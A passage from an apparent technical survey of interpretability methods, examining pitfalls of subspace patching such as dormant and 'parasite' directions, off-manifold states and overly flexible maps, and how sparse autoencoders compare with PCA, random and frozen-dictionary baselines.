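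The second direction doesn't have to be dormant. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that chooses between "is" and "are" by the number of the subject, with an added neuron that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections. If this neuron is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", and the value along the direction that controls the verb is −1 for a singular subject, the two states are (−2, −1) and (2, −1). Patching the same diagonal direction from the woman's sentence into the man's adds (2, 2) and gives (0, 1). The value along the verb direction is now positive, so the model predicts "are". A researcher could wrongly conclude that the subject's gender determines the number of the verb.

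*Parasite Features* uses the term "parasite feature" for a feature that combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. The paper reports finding such features with DAS in pretrained models, for both subject-verb agreement and two-digit addition. The maps were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations. High interchange accuracy for a variable like the carry is therefore not enough to show that the model computes it.

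A random baseline won't reveal either problem. A patch turns a difference along one direction into a change along another through the off-diagonal entries of P. For two perpendicular directions, such an entry can be as large as 0.5, its value in both examples. In a random subspace it is typically about √k/d, or 0.002 for 64 of 4,096 dimensions. Patching the random subspace therefore has almost no effect, and the spurious subspace scores much higher.

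PCA is more useful as a control for dormant pathways. A direction that is constant over all inputs has no variance, so the leading components are perpendicular to it, and patching them doesn't change the activation along it. If PCA matches DAS, a dormant pathway isn't needed to explain the score. If DAS scores higher, it may have found a low-variance direction that the network normally uses, like those in the oblique networks of Schuessler and colleagues, or it may have used a dormant one.

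Parasite features are harder to detect with PCA because both of their directions vary. If the leading components include both directions, patching copies each coordinate separately. The subject is singular in both sentences, so the model still predicts "is". DAS produces the false effect and PCA does not, so comparing them makes the parasite feature look like a real discovery.

### States that the network never produces

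A patched state combines parts of two different states, so it may be unlike any state that occurs naturally. For example, if the states fill a disc of radius r, with the source at (r, 0) and the base at (0, r), replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps will produce a state outside any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

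They also tested three methods in practice: adding the average difference between two groups of states, replacing states with an SAE's reconstructions, and a variant of DAS in a 7-billion-parameter language model. All three produced states that differed more from the natural ones than the natural ones did from each other.

Whether these unusual states matter depends on how the later layers respond to them. In a small network built by Grant and colleagues, adding the average difference between classes A and B to a class B state makes the network choose A, as intended. But for one of the two class B states, this patch works only because it activates a unit that is inactive for every natural state of either class. The same patch can also have effects that appear only in other contexts, which a limited set of test inputs may miss.

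An intervention on a hidden state may change the network's answer only because it produces an unnatural state. Intervening on a small random subspace is a poor control for this, because the state stays close to a natural one. A random change of the same length as the learned one is a better control. If it often produces the same answer, the disturbance itself probably causes that answer. If it doesn't, the learned change might still work through units that are normally inactive. Intervening on PCA components can also produce unnatural states, because uncorrelated components can still depend on each other. For example, if the states fill a disc, combining the first component of one state with the second component of another can give a point outside the disc.

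A more direct approach is to measure how far the patched states are from natural ones and penalise that distance during training. Grant and colleagues did this by averaging natural states that have the desired values of the variables and pulling the patched state towards that average. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the distance without lowering interchange accuracy. In a synthetic task, training on this term alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with 99.9% accuracy compared with 99.7% for ordinary DAS. It also generalised better to classes left out of training.

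### Maps that are too flexible

DAS uses rotations, but an interchange intervention works with any invertible map from the hidden state to new coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the map, a perfect alignment exists between a network and practically any algorithm for the same task. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different hidden states, so that a state identifies its input, and that every layer has at least one state leading to each possible output. Under these conditions, a sufficiently complex map can send every combination of swapped coordinates to a state that happens to produce the required answer.

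Such maps can be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on IOI with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The maps reached 100% interchange accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't formally justify preferring linear maps on that basis. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task.

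Using PCA and random subspaces as baselines would make the nonlinear result look better than it is. Both are linear and would probably do badly on an untrained network, so the nonlinear map would beat them there by a huge margin. Running the same method on a network with random weights exposes this problem. Stricter held-out data also helps. The nonlinear map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that didn't appear in training.

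### Swapping the part that was left out

Interchange accuracy tests only the k directions that a researcher patches. The metrics that Méloux and colleagues found reliable also involve intervening on what the explanation leaves out. For a subspace, this means replacing the values along the other d − k directions with those from a second input, while the subspace keeps its value from the base input. If the subspace holds the variable and the two inputs differ only in that variable, the output should stay the same.

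This test detects both spurious subspaces above. In the dormant example, swapping everything except u adds (1, −1) to the base state and gives (0, −1). The dormant coordinate changes even though the supposed variable does not. In the verb example, swapping everything except u from the man's sentence into the woman's adds (−2, 2) to (2, −1) and gives (0, 1), so the model switches to "are". Swapping from the woman's sentence into the man's gives (0, −3) and the model still predicts "is", so a researcher should test each pair in both directions.

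A random subspace is a much more useful baseline here than in ordinary patching. Swapping the 4,032 of 4,096 dimensions that lie outside it carries over 98.4% of the difference on average, so the output should nearly always follow the source. A learned subspace that keeps the output at its base value therefore passes a test that a random one would almost always fail. Failing the test is less conclusive, because the network may hold a second copy of the variable outside the subspace.

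## Sparse autoencoders against PCA and random baselines

Most of the learned summaries discussed so far use the same k directions for every input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses a different small set of directions for each hidden state, so it isn't obvious which PCA or random baseline has the same size.

### How an SAE describes a state

An SAE has a *dictionary* of m directions in the state space, with m usually several times larger than d. It works in three steps:

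1. The *encoder*, a trained m × d matrix, computes a score for every dictionary entry.
2. A cut-off sets most of the scores to zero. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the k largest.
3. The *decoder* rebuilds the state by adding up the directions of the active entries, each multiplied by its score:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_{j\ \text{active}} z_j\, d_j$$

Here dⱼ is the direction of entry j, zⱼ is its score and b is a constant vector. Training reduces the reconstruction error without using a target. Researchers hope that each entry will correspond to one concept, since a network may represent many thousands of concepts while any one text involves only a few.

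Suppose that d = 100 and that every state is a multiple of one of 1,000 directions, all equally common and evenly spread. An SAE with 1,000 entries can rebuild each state perfectly from one active entry. The first principal component explains little more than 1% of the variance, and PCA needs all 100 components to rebuild every state perfectly. PCA still finds the best single subspace, but the SAE can use whichever of its 1,000 one-dimensional subspaces fits each state.

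### Matching the size

Take an SAE with m = 73,728 entries, of which k = 160 are active, on a state with d = 2,304. A researcher could match PCA to it in several ways:

| Matched quantity | Components PCA may keep |
|---|---|
| Active entries | 160 |
| Bits, at 8 bits per number | 365 |
| Dictionary size | All 2,304, which gives perfect reconstruction |

The middle row also counts the bits needed to state which of the SAE's entries are active. There are C(73,728, 160) possible sets, so this takes log₂ C(73,728, 160) ≈ 1,640 bits. The 160 scores take another 1,280 bits at 8 bits each, and the total of 2,920 bits is enough for 365 principal components. At 4 bits per number, the SAE's total would be enough for 570. PCA always keeps the same components, so its description doesn't need to state which ones.

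Matching only the number of active entries, k, favours the SAE, because a larger dictionary can make up for a small k. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that if a feature occupies D dimensions and k is smaller than D, the number of dictionary directions needed for an error ε grows at least like (1/ε)^((D−k)/k). Some features are rings, such as the days of the week in the hidden states of Mistral-7B. With one active entry, an SAE needs 32 directions to reconstruct every point on a circle to within 10% of the radius, and 63 to get within 5%. With two active entries, four directions are enough for a perfect reconstruction, while PCA needs two components.

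### Letting PCA choose for each state

PCA can also choose different components for different states. A researcher computes all the components, then keeps only the k with the largest values for each state. Delisle and Tan compared this adaptive version with ordinary PCA and with TopK SAEs at k = 64, using dictionaries four times as large as d. Because the first component dominates in these models, they measured the share of the remaining variance that each method left unexplained:

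| Model | Leading 64 components | Best 64 for each state | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% | 14% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 74% | 64% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 59% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59% | 47% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 43% | 21% |

The SAE did better than PCA in all nine models tested. Adaptive selection closed between 23% and 57% of the gap between ordinary PCA and the SAE, so a good part of the SAE's advantage over PCA doesn't come from learned directions. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for two sets of embeddings of places on the Earth's surface. With 16 active entries, adaptive selection closed 67% of the gap in one set and 50% in the other.

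The rest of the SAE's advantage comes from its dictionary, which is both learned and larger. Neither experiment separates these two effects or matches the number of bits.

### Clustering, and the PCA baseline in SAEBench

K-means clustering, which replaces each state with the average of its cluster, is close to an SAE with a single active entry. *SplInterp* (2025) describes SAEs as a bridge between k-means and PCA.

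Stefan Heimersheim compared k-means with SAEs in an informal weekend experiment on Pythia-70M, a small language model with d = 512. With about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters, matching the SAEs' dictionary sizes, k-means explained 72% to 87% of the variance. PCA followed by clustering did roughly as well as ordinary SAEs, while better SAE designs scored higher. He concluded the result was evidence neither for nor against SAEs. Someone who repeated the comparison on GPT-2 got about 87% for clustering and 95% for an SAE with 32 active entries.

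These percentages may be high largely because of the first principal component, which held 82% of the variance in the middle layer of Pythia-70M when Delisle and Tan measured it. If it was about as dominant in Heimersheim's data, k-means could have reached 80% by tracking that one direction. He also got 70% to 85% on random data, but warned against trusting this figure because he hadn't checked the code. Choosing one of 16,000 clusters conveys only 14 bits, which can explain at most about 4% of the variance of 512 independent Gaussian coordinates with equal variances. If his figure is right, the random data must have had very unequal variances.

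*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced what has become the standard set of tests for SAEs. Its PCA baseline keeps practically all the components, so it reconstructs the state perfectly but uses about d active entries. For Gemma-2-2B, that is about 2,304, compared with 20 to 1,000 for the SAEs trained in the paper. The baseline's reconstruction score is therefore not a useful comparison.

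PCA is a more useful baseline in *sparse probing*, where a researcher picks the one or five entries most related to a concept and trains a probe on only those. The probe uses the same number of entries from each method, although the researcher can choose from up to 65,000 SAE entries and only 2,304 PCA entries. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baseline methods outperform SAEs on several of their tasks.

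### Good reconstruction without the right directions

Even if an SAE reconstructs states much better than PCA, that doesn't show it has found the directions behind the data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial states with d = 100 from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

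When all directions were equally common, three of the four sparse autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, one of these three, recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions (with a cosine above 0.8). The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones.

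In the equally common case, the variance is spread almost evenly over the 100 dimensions, so the first 20 principal components would explain only about a quarter of it. All three failed SAEs would have explained much more.

### Frozen dictionaries

For real language models, nobody knows the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues therefore asked in February 2026 how well an SAE does when part of it stays random. They trained three restricted versions:

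- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions are random and stay fixed, while the encoder trains normally.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that the encoder reads are random and fixed, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder train.

They used layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with dictionaries 32 times as large as d and 500 million tokens of training text. They scored each SAE in four ways. *Explained variance* measures reconstruction. For *interpretability*, one language model describes when an entry is active, and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The other two scores come from sparse probing and RAVEL, the editing task that also appears in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

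These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active entries, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one entry | Probing, five entries | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 for interpretability, and the soft-frozen one scored 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the entries scored above 0.7.

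Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the frozen versions match fully trained SAEs is too strong, because it takes the best frozen version for each score. The soft-frozen decoder does well in reconstruction, interpretability and editing but is 13 points behind in five-entry probing. The frozen decoder does best in probing but much worse in reconstruction and editing.

They report that the best frozen version is 3% to 8% less accurate than the fully trained SAE in five-entry probing, across both models and two SAE designs. These percentages are relative to the full accuracy, which includes the 50% that guessing gives. The best frozen version loses 7% to 18% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

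Each average comes from only three training runs, too few to establish that two versions are equal. The fully trained SAE was still significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for one-entry probing and in 20 of 30 for editing.

The editing scores are informative only in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In the other two layers, every version, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 on this task, as in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

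### A random dictionary is not a random subspace

The frozen-decoder SAE on Gemma-2-2B has a trained encoder with 73,728 × 2,304 weights, or about 170 million, whereas a random subspace has no trained parts.

Choosing which random directions to use for each state greatly improves reconstruction. If a state points in a random direction in 2,304 dimensions, a random 160-dimensional subspace keeps 6.9% of its squared length on average. If we instead draw 73,728 random directions and use the 160 closest to each state, their squared cosines with the state add up to about 0.69. These directions overlap a little because they all lean towards the state, so with the best weights they reconstruct about 43% of its squared length. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoder also explained 43% of the variance when they drew its directions uniformly, though the close match is partly luck because real states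 don't vary equally in all directions. The 0.57 in the table comes from directions drawn to follow the covariance of the states, so that version uses information about the data.

A frozen decoder is also a weak restriction for interpretability and probing, because both scores depend on when an entry is active, which the encoder determines. An encoder can learn to detect legal language perfectly even if the decoder then adds a meaningless direction. The frozen encoder is the relevant control, and it scored worse on both.

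The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a lot. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which leaves room for a perpendicular part of length 0.6. It can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of lining up exactly with a given feature, but this does not rule out partial alignment. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, while one-entry probing hardly changed.

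The results show that an SAE can score well even if its dictionary directions don't match the network's features, but not that SAEs learn nothing.

### SAEs on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, left the SAE alone and randomised the network instead. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active entries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in several versions:

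- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- the model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, with or without the word embeddings
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every word embedding, as a negative control

At many model sizes and layers, the SAEs had similar reconstruction and interpretability scores on trained and randomised models, though the difference was larger in the smallest models, such as Pythia-70M. With noise as input, interpretability scores were close to chance.

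As in the BERT demonstration, random weights preserve some information about the input words, so an SAE can find entries that respond to a single word. These entries get high interpretability scores because they are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each entry's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features, but stayed low in the randomised models.

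Comparing against an untrained network tests whether a score depends on what the network learned, while comparing against a frozen dictionary tests whether it depends on what the SAE learned. For example, an SAE with excellent directions for single words would beat a frozen dictionary but score about the same on an untrained network.

The scoring method also matters. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarizes other interpretability researchers' replies as saying that the results are valid, but that the automated scoring partly explains them. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. That study could check entries against known facts about the board, which is a stricter test than whether a language model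 can describe them.

### Are the scores too coarse?

One reply to these results is that the tests can't distinguish good SAEs from bad ones, so a near-tie is weak evidence about SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) strongly supports this reply. Chanin ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed. In one-entry probing, a difference between two SAEs scored once each is reliable only if it is at least 0.035. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 in the frozen-decoder experiment is smaller than that, although averaging over three runs makes it more reliable.

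Two other SAEBench scores, which measure how cleanly one can remove a concept, got worse during training. When Chanin compared four variants of one design, only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven were basic reconstruction measures. A newer probing test with 113 datasets instead of 5 did best among the rest, with a threshold of 0.004 for one entry. Repeating the frozen-dictionary comparison with this test would be an easy improvement.

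Reconstruction is thus the most sensitive score, and fully trained SAEs clearly do best on it, but it is also the least informative about whether the directions are right. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found another example in artificial data. A design with a more flexible encoder improved its reconstruction by exploiting overlaps between features, without learning the features themselves.

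Coarse tests also weaken the case for SAEs, because researchers have cited high scores on them as evidence that SAEs find real features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict against SAEs.

### Newer designs

The frozen-dictionary experiments on language models cover four SAE designs (ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU), so newer designs might do better. *Matryoshka* SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, did best on five of SAEBench's eight measures at typical sparsity, despite slightly worse reconstruction. But they did poorly on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

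Dalili and Mahdavi replace each dictionary direction with a small subspace, so that a single entry can represent a family of related concepts, such as the months arranged in a ring. On GPT-2, with matched budgets, the subspaces predicted the members of these families from a few numbers more accurately than single directions did, but reconstructed the hidden states less well.

Delisle and Tan remove the first principal component from the states, train an SAE on the rest, and then add the component back. In Qwen-2.5-7B this cut the unexplained variance outside the first component by 34%, and putting the rebuilt states into the model did 44% less damage to its predictions. In the other eight models the unexplained variance fell by only 1% to 5%.

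Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions alongside any new design, with the same data and settings, and comparing them separately on each score.

### Finding things nobody was looking for

Probing and editing both start from a concept the researcher has already chosen. If labels are available, a supervised method is the natural comparison. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested SAEs on probing with scarce, unbalanced or noisy labels, and Chanin cites it among the work that questions how well SAEs compare with supervised baselines. Defenders of SAEs can reply that SAEs are mainly meant to suggest concepts nobody thought to label. PLS can't do this because it needs a target.

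An experiment by Delisle and Tan comes fairly close to testing this. They ranked SAE entries by how much removing each one harmed a model's predictions on Wikipedia text, without any particular behaviour in mind, and kept the top 50. They then tried to change the number of a verb, for instance from "is" to "are", by editing five entries from this shortlist. In Gemma-2-2B this worked for 65% of the prompts, compared with 0% for shortlists of 50 random entries from the same SAE.

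In Pythia-1.4B, the top 50 entries also scored 0%, because entries that together reconstruct the first principal component filled the ranking. After Delisle and Tan excluded those entries, the success rate rose to 32%. An SAE can thus shortlist useful entries before a task is specified, but a researcher who doesn't check for a dominant component may miss them.

Random entries are easy to beat here because most of a dictionary has nothing to do with verbs. A shortlist of 50 principal components, or of the 50 most important entries of a frozen-decoder SAE, would be harder to beat. Like the SAE, both methods are fitted without the target, and both could produce useful directions.
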